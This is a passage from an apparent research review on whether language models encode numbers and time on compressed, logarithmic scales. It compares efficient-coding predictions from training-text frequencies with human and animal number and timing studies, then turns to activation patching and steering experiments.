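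The arrangement changes over the four tokens that end the user's turn and begin the model's. At the first, the horizons are in order, but prompts that lead to the short-term choice overlap with those that lead to the long-term one. By the fourth, the two sets of prompts form separate groups. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the range of horizons into a binary preference. That slightly overstates the change, because their three-dimensional plots still show the horizons in order within each group. Prompts without a stated horizon begin off the curve and move onto it over the same tokens.

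They also report that the direction for time horizon flips within the prompt, with short horizons at the negative end at one position and at the positive end at another. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and they fitted a separate PCA at each position and layer and matched signs only between neighbours.

None of these results test a logarithmic scale against a linear one. The researchers correlated positions with the logarithm of the horizon, but they used rank correlations, which are the same with or without the logarithm. The curve is not evidence of compression either, since PCA can bend evenly spaced points into an arch, as it does with years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues advise caution about the curve because they saw it in two-dimensional views of 2,560-dimensional activations. Their study is also not fully independent of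 Gupta and Shenk's, since Justin Shenk is an author of both and both use versions of Qwen3-4B.

Units are also still a problem, because the 16 horizons use eight unit words, from seconds to centuries, and no two horizons express the same length of time in different units. A model would produce ordered clusters if it arranged those eight words in sequence. The horizons include 5 decades, 1 century and 2 centuries, each twice as long as the one before. On a logarithmic scale of duration, the step from 5 decades to 1 century should be as wide as the step from 1 century to 2 centuries. If the first step were wider, the unit word would be contributing to the spacing.

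## What the training text predicts

Efficient coding is a standard explanation for compressed scales in animals. The theory holds that a system with limited capacity gives finer resolution to the values it encounters most often. Several groups have extended it to language models, where it predicts the shape of a scale from how often each value appears in text, which researchers can count separately.

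### From frequency to a scale

As *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* explains, a neuron has a limited range of responses, so most of that range should go to stimuli that are frequent or that matter for behaviour. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, work out what this implies for numbers. They assume that a model stores each number s at a position f(s) between 0 and 1, and that the noise in reading the position is the same everywhere. The rest follows in four steps:

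1. Neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart where the scale is steeper, so resolution at s is proportional to the steepness f′(s).
2. Training rewards resolution at s in proportion to p(s), the frequency of s in text, with diminishing returns. The best scale therefore maximises the total of p(s) · log f′(s) over all numbers.
3. The scale has a fixed length, so more room for one number leaves less for the others.
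4. At the optimum, a little extra room is worth the same everywhere. Its value at s is p(s)/f′(s), so f′(s) must be proportional to p(s).

If a scale's slope at each number is proportional to how often that number is mentioned, the number's position is the running total of frequency up to that point. The position of 100, for example, is the share of all number mentions that are 100 or less. If the frequency p(s) is proportional to 1/s, the numbers from 1 to 10 get as many mentions as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold step then takes up the same length on the scale, so the scale is logarithmic.

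The assumption about rewards is plausible for a language model, because a number that appears ten times as often gives the model ten times as many examples to learn from. The assumption of a limited range is more doubtful, because an activation has thousands of entries and models also represent exact digits and remainders, which a single noisy position could not encode.

Wu and colleagues also recorded individual neurons in 17 models reading the numbers from 1 to 40. Some neurons responded more strongly as the numbers grew, and some more weakly. Others responded most to a number in the middle, and these made up 43 per cent of the best-tuned neurons in Llama-3.1-70B. Wu and colleagues conclude that models only partly follow the theory, though they note that the theory concerns the overall position and not single neurons. A group of neurons that peak at different numbers could still form a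 logarithmic scale if more of them peaked at small numbers.

### Six million integers

Cacioli counted 6,046,515 mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The collection is a stand-in for the training text of the models in that study, which their developers have not published. Frequency fell as s^−0.773, more slowly than 1/s. The running total from 1 to s is then

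(s^0.227 − 1) / 0.227

which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.23. Each tenfold step takes up 10^0.227, or about 1.7, times as much room as the one before.

Cacioli argues that the difference doesn't matter, because the theory gives approximately logarithmic compression for any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. Whether that is right depends on what the scale is supposed to optimise. If it maximises information, as in the derivation above and Cacioli's own description of the theory, frequency exponents of 0.5 and 1.5 give power laws with exponents of 0.5 and −0.5. Each tenfold step would then be 3.2 times as wide as the one before in the first case and about a third as wide in the second, which is too uneven to call approximately logarithmic.

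The predicted scale depends on the goal. In *Implicit encoding of prior probabilities in optimal neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli analysed several goals for groups of neurons and found that the ability to tell stimuli apart always varied as a power of how often they occur. The table applies three goals to Cacioli's counts, assuming a single noisy position, as Wu and colleagues do. Positions are percentages of the distance from 1 to 1,000.

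| Goal | Exponent of the scale | Growth per tenfold step | Position of 10 | Position of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 0.23 | 1.7 | 18 | 49 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.74 | 5.5 | 3 | 18 |
| Smallest squared percentage error | 0.08 | 1.2 | 28 | 61 |
| *Cacioli's fit to the models* | *0.01* | *1.02* | *33* | *66* |

Cacioli's claim works best if errors are measured as percentages. The exponent then stays between 0.17 and −0.17 over the whole range of frequencies that Cacioli mentions. But measuring errors this way already builds in much of the compression that the claim is meant to explain, since the exponent would be 0.33 even if every number were equally common.

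The models therefore seem to compress numbers more than the information version predicts. AlQuabeh and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their scaling index measures the growth per step, so the information version predicts an index of about 1.7. The five models whose leading direction put the numbers in order scored between 0.54 and 1.33. Uneven noise could account for some of the gap, because *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* found that representations of small numbers vary more, so the distances between them may overstate how well models tell small numbers apart.

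Cacioli also checked the counts against Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many kinds of real-world figures. Under the law, the share of numbers beginning with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or 30.1 per cent for 1 and 4.6 per cent for 9. The counts came within one or two percentage points of these shares. This is weaker support for a 1/s distribution than it seems, because the law covers only first digits. A text could follow it and still contain a thousand times as many three-digit numbers as one-digit ones.

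The two results also don't quite fit together. If frequency followed the fitted curve exactly, only about 26 per cent of the numbers would begin with 1. The real counts must depart from the curve somewhere, perhaps at round numbers such as 10 and 100. Their running total would then rise unevenly, with wider spacing around the popular numbers. Cacioli had both the counts and the distances between activations but compared the distances only with smooth curves. Comparing them with the actual running total would test the theory more specifically and require no new data.

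### Flatter frequencies and weaker compression

If efficient coding is right, models trained on text with relatively more large numbers should have less compressed number lines. Awad and colleagues tested this by counting the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented training corpora and fitting a power law to each. They compared these fits with the compression they had estimated in nine base models trained on those corpora. Number lines were less compressed in models trained on corpora where frequency fell more slowly as numbers got larger.

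The evidence is limited because the nine models provide only four frequency exponents, one for each training corpus. If frequency had no effect, the four corpora would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24. Models trained on different corpora usually also differ in tokeniser, size and training method. A corpus with more large numbers may contain more mathematics or code, which could improve number representations for other reasons. The range up to 10,000 also includes calendar years, so the fitted exponent partly depends on how often a corpus mentions dates.

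### Two other ways frequency could compress a scale

Frequency could produce a logarithmic scale without any efficient allocation of resolution. If frequency follows a power law, its logarithm is

log p(s) = c − 0.773 · log s

so a model that arranged numbers purely by the logarithm of their frequency would space them logarithmically, whatever the exponent. A language model has good reason to hold this quantity, because it has to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, which proposes a new way to feed numbers into models, maintain that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect frequency and not numerical properties. This account fits an exponent near 0.01 better than the information version of efficient coding does. Cacioli's finding that distances between nouns barely follow frequency counts against it, though nouns differ in meaning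 in many more ways than numbers do. Pairs such as 97 and 100, which are close in size but presumably far apart in frequency, would be a more direct test.

The representations of rare numbers might also be close together because the model has learned too little about those numbers to tell them apart. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that models' representations of facts, such as which city is a country's capital, depend strongly on how often the two terms appear together in training text. If numbers behave similarly, compression should weaken as training continues, whereas compression caused by limited capacity should remain. Researchers could check this in models with public checkpoints from several stages of training.

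### Calendar years in embedding models

The running-total rule puts the most space between the years that texts mention most, which are recent ones, and little between years in the remote past or the future. This would explain why models rate future years as especially similar. But the rule would produce a logarithmic scale around the present only if mentions of a year fell in inverse proportion to its distance from the present.

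Li and colleagues looked for the structure of the training text in three embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, usually for search. They gave each model the same thousand years as before and measured how similar the lists were for every pair of years. On a two-dimensional map of the results, years in the remote past and the remote future formed dense clusters, and future years were particularly alike. Li and colleagues conclude that the training text has a non-linear temporal structure, which language models learn.

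Embedding models provide weak evidence of this because they are trained networks themselves. Google's is based on its Gemini language model and Alibaba's on its Qwen3 models, so their clusters could come from the same learning process that Li and colleagues want to explain. The fits don't establish compression either. The reference distance from 2025 explained 64 per cent of the variation in Alibaba's model, 57 in OpenAI's and 52 in Google's. These figures are higher than those for most language models' ratings, but evenly spaced years would give about 69 per cent. Edit distance explained 53 or 54 per cent in all three and was the best predictor in Google's, so spelling could account for much of the pattern.

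### Which numbers appear together

In the theory that Karkada and colleagues propose for years, the frequency of individual words largely cancels out. The word embeddings they study are learned so that the product of two words' lists approximates

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear close together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. A year's popularity therefore has no direct effect on its position, whereas in efficient coding it determines everything.

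Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another case but tested only months, years and places. Their mathematics would give a logarithmic number line if the tendency of two numbers to appear together depended on their ratio. This is plausible, since a text that mentions 10 is perhaps as likely to mention 20 as a text that mentions 500 is to mention 1,000. If the tendency also fell off exponentially with the difference in logarithms, the squared distance between x and y would be proportional to

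1 − (smaller / larger)^k

for some constant k. Counting pairs of numbers in Wikipedia would show whether ratios or differences matter, and it wouldn't require training a model.

The theory also suggests that the effect could persist despite large changes to the text. Karkada and colleagues removed the data on how often months appear together, and the months still formed a circle in the embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" appear more with some months than with others, and a handful of these words was enough to recover the order. Similarly, words such as "dozen", "crowd" and "population" might keep numbers in order even if no two numbers appeared together.

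### Training on altered text

All the evidence linking training text to compression in language models is correlational, as both Cacioli and Awad et al. acknowledge about their own results. In ordinary text, larger numbers are rarer, longer and used for different subjects, so comparing existing models cannot separate these influences. Separating them requires training models on text with altered number frequencies.

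Fu and colleagues have come closest. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies, which removed any link between a number and its context. The embeddings of models trained on this version still had the wave-like peaks, but probes could no longer read last digits from them. Fu and colleagues did not measure compression, but they have released their models, so others could. A logarithmic scale in a model trained on the scrambled text would have to come from frequency alone, because representing a number's size would not help a model predict that text.

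The full experiment would change the frequencies and keep the contexts, for example by repeating or dropping passages according to the numbers in them. The accounts make different predictions:

| Frequency of s in the text | Efficient coding (most information) | Position reflects log frequency | Co-occurrence depends on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all s | Linear | No scale | Logarithmic |
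| s^−0.77, as on the web | Power law, exponent 0.23 | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| s^−1 | Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| s^−1.5 | Levels off towards a ceiling | Logarithmic, about twice as long | Logarithmic |

A local change in frequency might be even more informative. Under the information version of efficient coding, if the numbers from 400 to 499 became ten times as common, their share of the scale from 1 to 1,000 would rise from 5 to 36 per cent. Their digits and tokens would stay the same, so neither could explain the increase.

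Smaller experiments suggest that representations may not simply follow how common each value is in training. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* examined small networks that had learned from differently distributed stimuli. The neurons' preferred stimuli clustered on either side of the most common values rather than at them, possibly because a neuron distinguishes stimuli best on the slope of its response curve. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), pairs of networks learned to communicate the numbers 1 to 5 through sketches. Giving them between 100 and 700 examples of each number had no clear effect on how complex the sketches were, though the study did not measure the spacing of the representations.

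The hardest part would be changing how often the numbers appear without changing the subject matter. Passages full of large numbers tend to be about money, populations or dates, so repeating those passages also trains a model more on those topics. A control could repeat passages on the same topics that contain few numbers. If compression changed as much in the control, the frequency of the numbers would not be the cause.

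## Number and time judgment in people and in models

Experiments show that people and animals find two quantities harder to tell apart as their ratio approaches 1. Psychologists still disagree about which mental scale produces this effect, although papers on language models often treat it as settled that the scale is logarithmic. Educated adults place written numerals, the format language models read, on a nearly linear scale, but they place large clouds of dots on a compressed one.

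### Comparing two digits

In *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked how adults tell which of two digits is larger. People might remember the answer for every pair, count the steps from one digit to the other, or compare digits much as they compare the lengths of two lines. According to *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022), the participants were female students at Stanford University, who picked the larger of two digits from 1 to 9 as quickly and accurately as they could.

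People took longer to choose the larger of two digits, and made slightly more errors, when the digits were close together. If they were counting from one digit to the other, the reverse would happen, because distant digits have more steps between them. If they were recalling memorized answers, there would be no obvious reason for distance to matter. Moyer and Landauer reported that the response times also fitted an equation for judgments of physical magnitudes.

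The ratio between the digits also mattered. The digits 8 and 9 were harder to compare than 2 and 3, so either the scale is compressed or the noise grows with the size of the numbers.

### Placing numbers on a line

Response times can't separate those two explanations, so psychologists began asking people to show where numbers belong on a line. In *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, Siegler and Opfer (2003) gave children and adults a line labeled only at its ends, with 0 and 100 or 0 and 1,000, and asked them to mark the positions of other numbers. If people read these positions directly from an internal scale, their marks plotted against the numbers should form a curve if the scale is logarithmic, or a straight line with more scatter at larger numbers if the scale is linear and its noise grows with the number.

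On the line to 1,000, a logarithm fitted the estimates of over 90 per cent of second graders better than a straight line did. For sixth graders and adults, the straight line fitted better. The number 150 falls 73 per cent of the way along a logarithmic line from 1 to 1,000, but only 15 per cent of the way along a linear one. Fourth graders split about evenly, and the same children gave more linear answers on the line to 100. Siegler and Opfer therefore rejected both single-scale theories and proposed that each child has several representations of number and gets better at choosing a suitable one.

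*Developmental Change in Numerical Estimation* argues that children judge what share of the whole line a number takes up, and that biases in judging proportions distort their answers. It disputes that there are two scales to choose between. The proportional account fitted the estimates better at every age tested, for individuals as well as groups.

In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) tested 33 Mundurucú adults and children to see how people place numbers on a line without schooling. The Mundurucú are an Amazonian people with few number words and little access to rulers, graphs or formal education. A screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. After two training trials using only those end points, participants pointed to where other quantities belonged. The quantities were presented as dots, tones, or spoken words in Mundurucú or Portuguese.

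A linear fit explained 91 to 93 per cent of the variation in average positions, but it would explain almost as much, 91 per cent, if the positions were perfectly logarithmic, because a logarithm bends so little between 1 and 10. The evidence for compression is the curvature that remained after the linear fit, which was significant for every format, though only just for Portuguese words. Participants also put the middle of the range at 3 or 4, as a logarithmic scale does, rather than at 5 or 6. Dehaene and colleagues tested only a logarithmic term for the curvature, so a power law might have fit equally well.

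American adults placed numerals linearly, along with sets of one to ten dots, which they could count. They placed tones and sets of 10 to 100 dots on a compressed scale. The Mundurucú with the most education placed Portuguese numerals linearly but still used a compressed scale for Mundurucú numerals and dots. One person can evidently use both scales for the same quantities, depending on the format.

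Two later findings cast doubt on Dehaene and colleagues' conclusion that logarithmic number lines are a universal starting point. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* argues that the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, who have number concepts, do not have a number line. When placing numbers on a line, Yupno adults used only its two ends. *More linear than log?* reports that when three- to five-year-olds placed quantities shown without numerals, a straight line fitted their estimates better than a logarithm.

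In *Fast or Slow?*, university students gave linear answers when they responded slowly, but some of their fast answers were compressed. People who have time can correct a first impression, so their final answers are a poor guide to the scale of that impression.

### Neurons and timing in animals

Researchers can look for the scale in animals' neurons, without using a pointing task. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys while they judged how many items a display contained. Each number neuron responds most to one quantity and less to nearby quantities. Neurons that respond most to larger quantities also respond to a wider range of them.

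Responses that widen as numbers grow would also fit a linear scale with growing noise. Nieder and Miller also examined the shape of the responses and found that a compressed scale best described both the neurons and the monkeys' choices. The compression was present when the monkeys first saw the display and did not increase while they held the number in memory. The results fit either a logarithm or a power law and, like most of the work on language models, do not distinguish between them.

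Gibbon's 1977 theory of animal timing, scalar expectancy theory, builds on classic evidence from animals that have learned to expect food after a fixed delay. They respond most around the right moment, and the spread of their responses grows in proportion to the delay. An animal whose responses typically miss a 20-second delay by 4 seconds would miss a 60-second delay by 12. This pattern, called scalar variability, is compatible with either a linear or a logarithmic scale, as is Weber's law.

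*Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* (2022) goes further by measuring the code itself in time cells, neurons that fire at particular moments after an event. In a logarithmic code, fewer cells cover each second as more time passes after the event, and each cell fires for longer. Some researchers propose a similar scale for calendar years in language models, with the finest resolution near the present.

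### Rival explanations of the human results

Gallistel and Gelman are the best-known defenders of a linear scale with scalar variability. Dehaene (2007) provides a way to compare their account with the logarithmic one. Each quantity n produces a position that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, with mean q(n) and standard deviation w(n). A person asked which of two quantities is larger picks the one with the higher position. If the larger quantity is r times the smaller, the chance of a correct answer is

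- Φ( ln r / (w√2) ) for a logarithmic scale with constant noise w
- Φ( (r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²)) ) for a linear scale with noise w·n

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Both formulas contain only the ratio, so both give Weber's law. They are also almost equal. With w = 0.2, each predicts 57 per cent correct at a ratio of 1.05, 74 per cent at 1.2, 92 per cent at 1.5 and 99 per cent at 2. Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, accept that the two accounts describe behaviour equally well.

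Estimates can be better than comparisons for telling a logarithmic scale from a linear one. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, a logarithmic scale fitted people's estimates far better than a linear one, by more than 380 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit. For comparisons, the logarithmic scale was 2 points better when everyone's answers were pooled and 3 points worse when each person was fitted separately.

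Arithmetic is another possible test of whether a scale is logarithmic, because adding positions on a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantities. An animal that adds accurately must either reverse the logarithmic compression or not use it in the first place. *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms* (Cicchini, Anobile and Burr, 2014) cites, as evidence against a logarithmic code, a report that monkeys add symbols almost linearly.

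Their own experiment suggests that curved number lines may instead result from divided attention. Five adults saw clouds of 2 to 86 dots for about a quarter of a second and marked each quantity on a line from 1 to 100. In half the trials, they also did a difficult visual task. On a measure where 0 is a straight line and 1 is a logarithmic curve, their answers scored 0.11 without the extra task and 0.38 with it.

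The answers leaned towards the previous trial's quantity, with an average weight of 8 per cent in the easy condition and 12 per cent in the hard one. A fixed logarithmic scale would not produce this effect, because each answer would be independent of the trial before. At 12 per cent, a person who sees 80 dots after a trial with 30 would answer 74. The next trial's quantity had no such effect, which rules out several statistical artefacts. Data from 68 schoolchildren also showed answers leaning towards the previous quantity.

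Averaging with earlier trials pulls estimates of large numbers down and estimates of small numbers up. People recognise the smallest quantities almost exactly, so those estimates hardly change, and the response curve flattens only at the top. A model with one adjustable constant for noise fitted the hard condition better than a mixture of a line and a logarithm, by 10 points on the Akaike criterion, and the two fitted the easy condition about equally well. Cicchini and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains for logarithmic coding of number in primate brains. That goes too far, because Nieder and Miller's recordings did not involve pointing at a line.

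*Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding* (Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also counts against the simplest version of the idea. In the study, 78 adults completed nine trials each. Compression was strong on the first trial, when there was no earlier trial to lean towards, and weakened afterwards. The researchers now attribute the compression to uncertainty combined with people's prior assumptions about the task.

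Even scalar variability, in which the scatter of answers grows in proportion to the quantity (a power of 1), is less general than theories suggest. In the 2014 experiment, the scatter grew as the quantity to the power 0.52 in the easy condition and 0.36 in the hard one. "Human-like" noise is therefore a loose standard for a language model.

### Language models comparing quantities

Early studies of models needed substitutes for response times. Shah and colleagues used the similarity of internal representations, while *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) used the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in its answers. When GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals, its confidence rose with the difference in size. When it compared numbers directly, its confidence was too high on every answer for any effect to appear.

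Cacioli tried to make the task harder by writing the two quantities in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The 1,500 pairs combined five base numbers with six ratios from 1.05 to 3. Separate tests used plain digits, or durations and distances in mixed units.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mixed wording (%) | 78.5 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
| Better predictor of accuracy | Ratio | Difference | Ratio |
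| Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.04 to 0.36 | Not reported | 0.04 to 1.53 |
| Correct, plain digits (%) | 99.9 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| Correct, durations (%) | 47.9 | 47.1 | Not tested |
| Correct, distances (%) | 49.7 | 50.0 | Not tested |

Cacioli notes that the Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25. This deserves little weight because the intervals around the estimates are so wide. Qwen's runs from 0.04 to 1.53.

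Llama's accuracy also differs from that of a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20, who would get 57 per cent of pairs right at a ratio of 1.05 and almost all of them right at a ratio of 3. Llama got 75 per cent right at 1.05 and 89 per cent at 3. Noise in a sense of magnitude can't explain why it got one in nine pairs wrong when one quantity was three times the other. More likely, Llama computed some expressions exactly and answered at random when it failed to. This would produce its scores if it computed the answer for about half of the closest pairs and four-fifths of the most distant ones.

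The human range of Weber fractions is a doubtful comparison for models, because psychologists usually measure them with dots or tones that people have no time to count. An adult who reads "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" can compare them exactly, so a model that fails on a fifth of such pairs is unlike an adult reader, whatever its Weber fraction.

The study also did not establish Weber's law, which requires the fraction to stay the same for small and large numbers. The registered plan required either a passed constancy test or an average fraction within the human range. Llama's average fraction was within that range, so Cacioli did not run the test. A related measure of sensitivity varied by 29 per cent across the five base numbers, which Cacioli describes as partial constancy.

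Mistral got 50 per cent right on plain digits in the control, probably because of the prompt, since it can evidently compare digits. Cacioli attributes the score to a broken link between Mistral's representation of numbers and its answers, but other results in the same study make this unlikely. Mistral got 75 per cent right with mixed wording and 86 per cent when a short passage mentioned the two quantities, and in the passage task its accuracy depended on their ratio. In a separate experiment, before any activations were altered, Llama got 97.6 per cent of digit comparisons right and Mistral got 99.4 per cent.

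The prompt may also have affected the results for durations and distances. Cacioli blames the mixed units, since a model has to convert "1 year" or "200 days" before it can compare them. But a model that always chose the same answer position would also score close to 50 per cent. Both models did this in the first version of the number task, until Cacioli labelled the answers and used the chat format. Cacioli planned a single-unit version but did not run it, so the chance scores don't show that these models lack a sense of duration.

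Models' internal activations also show a trace of the ratio effect. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, classifiers that predicted the result of a comparison from the activations did worse when the two numbers were close.

### A ratio effect learned from examples

A model trained without any words or numerals can still show a ratio effect. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter network only on sequences from randomly generated programs. They then put up to 8,192 solved comparisons of three-digit numbers in its prompt and asked it to name the larger of two new numbers.

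With the most examples, the model was right 97 per cent of the time when one number was half the other, and 68 per cent when the ratio was 14 to 15. Its accuracy in judging whether two numbers added up to more than a third number fell in the same way, from 93 to 62 per cent. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich liken the first result to Moyer and Landauer's and the second to the approximate arithmetic of preschool children.

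The frequency of numbers in ordinary text cannot have produced these effects, which counts against explaining ratio effects by training data alone. But the network could have produced them without a sense of magnitude, using the much simpler strategy of comparing only the first digits and guessing when they matched. If one three-digit number is half another, their first digits always differ, so this strategy would always be right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ in only 35 per cent of pairs, assuming an even spread of numbers. The strategy would then be right 68 per cent of the time, exactly as observed.

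Pairs with equal ratios would separate the two explanations. The ratio of 280 to 300 is the same as that of 308 to 330 (14 to 15), but only the first pair differs in its first digit. A network that represented magnitude noisily would be equally accurate on both pairs, while one that relied on first digits would get the first pair right and perform at chance on the second. The same control would improve tests of ordinary language models, which often represent digits separately.

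### Spread across five sentences

If models had human-like noise, their estimates would scatter more for large quantities than for small ones. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (April 2026), Cacioli looked for this pattern in activations, using data from the earlier study of distances, which had 26 numbers in five sentences each. Cacioli measured how far the five activations for each number lay from their average and fitted this spread to a power of the number.

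| Measure of spread | Exponent | Change from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | −0.031 to −0.046 | 19 to 27% smaller |
| All dimensions, sentence effects removed | −0.005 to −0.009 | 3 to 6% smaller |
| Along the main number direction | −0.085 to −0.210 | 44 to 77% smaller |
| *Cacioli's prediction from scalar variability* | *1* | *1,000 times larger* |

The exponents are averages over the upper 16 layers of Mistral and of two versions of Llama, and the changes in the last column follow from these exponents. Cacioli gives the first change as 10 to 15 per cent, which doesn't match the exponents. In every model, spread shrank as numbers grew. Cacioli concludes that models have the geometry of biological number systems but the opposite pattern of noise.

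That conclusion rests on the wrong prediction. Scalar variability describes how estimates scatter in the units of the quantity itself. On a logarithmic scale, constant internal noise already makes that scatter proportional to the quantity, which is why Dotan and Dehaene pair a logarithmic line with fixed noise. On a linear scale, the noise must grow in proportion to the number to produce the same scatter. If a system had both a logarithmic scale and proportional noise, the smallest noticeable difference would grow with the square of the number, and nobody reports that in animals.

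If a model's scale is logarithmic, the exponent should be 0. The exponents across all dimensions are close to 0, especially with sentence effects removed. Those along the number direction are further from 0. If the spread is noise, they would make the smallest noticeable difference grow as the number to the power 0.79 to 0.92, a moderate departure from Weber's law, which requires a power of 1. The scatter in Cicchini and colleagues' number-line experiment departed further from the law.

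The spread is probably not noise. A person who sees the same cloud of dots twice may give two different estimates, but a model computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Cacioli measures how much the surrounding sentence changes a number's activation, and calls this measure a proxy. These models process text from left to right, so only the words before the number can affect its activation, such as "The number" in "The number 40 is a quantity". The measure therefore depends on five short openings at most.

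Some of this variation may also be harmless. If a sentence shifts every number in the same way, two numbers in that sentence remain as easy to compare as before. Cacioli's second measure removes each sentence's average effect, which eliminates this shared shift and most of the trend.

The exponent was negative in all 48 combinations of model and layer, and Cacioli calculates a probability below one in 10¹⁴ that this happened by chance. But the 48 results are far from independent, because they come from the same numbers and sentences, and two of the three models are versions of Llama.

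Cacioli attributes the trend to common numbers appearing in more varied contexts, which leads models to represent them more flexibly. But frequency and size are as hard to separate here as they are for distances. If frequency is the cause, the representation of 500 should vary more than that of 487, although the numbers are almost the same size.

A better way to measure noise would be to train a probe to read numbers in some contexts, test it in thousands of others, and see whether its errors grow with the number. Only variation that interferes with reading the value would then count as noise.

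### Shared, missing and untested signatures

The table sets the main findings in people and animals beside the closest results from language models.

| Signature | People and animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Close quantities are harder to compare | Yes, even for single digits | Partly shared: present with mixed wording in two of three small models, almost absent for plain digits |
| The Weber fraction is the same at all sizes | Roughly, over limited ranges | No direct test |
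| Estimates scatter in proportion to size | Yes in timing, less so on number lines | Not measured in answers; spread of activations shrinks slightly |
| Numerals fall on a compressed line | In young children, rarely in educated adults | Distances between activations are compressed, but there is little evidence from answers |
| Answers lean towards the previous trial | Yes | No direct test |
| Time judgments depend on ratios | Yes | Chance performance, with mixed units and possible position bias |

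People and models differ most clearly in how they compare written numerals. Llama and Qwen compare plain digits almost without error, as adults do, but adults still take longer when the numbers are close. A model's confidence might substitute for response time if the numbers are long enough or the wording awkward enough that the model isn't always certain.

Published attempts to give language models the number-line task are hard to find, although it needs only text. A researcher could ask what percentage of the way from 0 to 1,000 the number 150 lies. Most current models would presumably calculate the answer and so respond linearly, as educated adults do with numerals. Asking a model to estimate the number of words in a passage it has just read would be closer to asking a person to estimate the number of dots in a cloud. Testing passages of 50, 500 and 5,000 words would show whether the estimates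 are compressed and whether their scatter grows with length.

Unlike a person, who remembers earlier trials, a model can be given each trial in a fresh conversation. Any compression that remains cannot come from the previous trial. Running the same trials in one long conversation would then show whether models' judgments shift towards the last quantity, as people's do. The prompts in AlQuabeh and colleagues' study put three random numbers before the one of interest, so a similar shift could have affected some of the measured distances.

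## Whether models use the compressed scale

Distances and probes show what information a model's activations hold, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe the effect on its output. Such experiments have given fairly good evidence that models use exact codes for numbers. Levy and Geva changed a model's answers by rotating its circular representations of digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark restored most of the correct answer's score using a helical representation of numbers. The evidence that models use a compressed scale is weaker, and most of it is equally consistent with a linear scale.

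### Patching and steering

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Which is larger, 40 or 60?" and "Which is larger, 80 or 60?". The researcher then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and save the activation for 80 at one layer.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and, at the same layer, overwrite the activation for 40 with the saved one.
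3. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the model now picks the first number.

If swapping an activation changes the model's answer, something in that activation affects it. But the activation holds the digits, the spelling and much else besides the number's size, so swapping all of it doesn't show what mattered. A narrower swap replaces only the part along one direction, such as the one a probe uses to read size.

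In steering, the researcher picks a direction, often from a probe, adds a fixed multiple of it to the activations, and observes which way the output changes. This requires no second prompt. A third method, ablation, removes the part of the activation that lies along one or more directions.

Patching or steering can show that changing part of an activation is enough to change the answer, and ablation can show that the answer depends on that part. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information along other directions or at other tokens. Positive results can also mislead, because a large intervention may produce activations unlike any the model normally has. The usual control is to intervene along random directions, but this only rules out the possibility that a change in any direction would have worked.

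An experiment could also test whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. Suppose a push along the size direction makes a model treat 10 as 20. The same push should make it treat 500 as 1,000 if the scale is logarithmic, or as 510 if it is linear. Most published experiments test only whether a push changes the answer.

### Stronger effects where the pattern is weaker

Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of each of the 26 test numbers and used its weights as the size direction. In 200 comparison prompts, Cacioli pushed the activations along this direction at four strengths and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Cacioli then repeated the test with ten random directions.

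In the registered version of this test, which used plain digits, Llama scored 51.5 per cent and Mistral 43.0 per cent, both below the pass mark of 75. Both models answered nearly all of these prompts correctly, so a push had little room to change anything. Cacioli therefore repeated the test, outside the registered plan, on the harder prompts with mixed wording.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions | Response to stronger pushes |
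|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 | Steady |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.22 | Flat |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 | Steady |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 | Flat |

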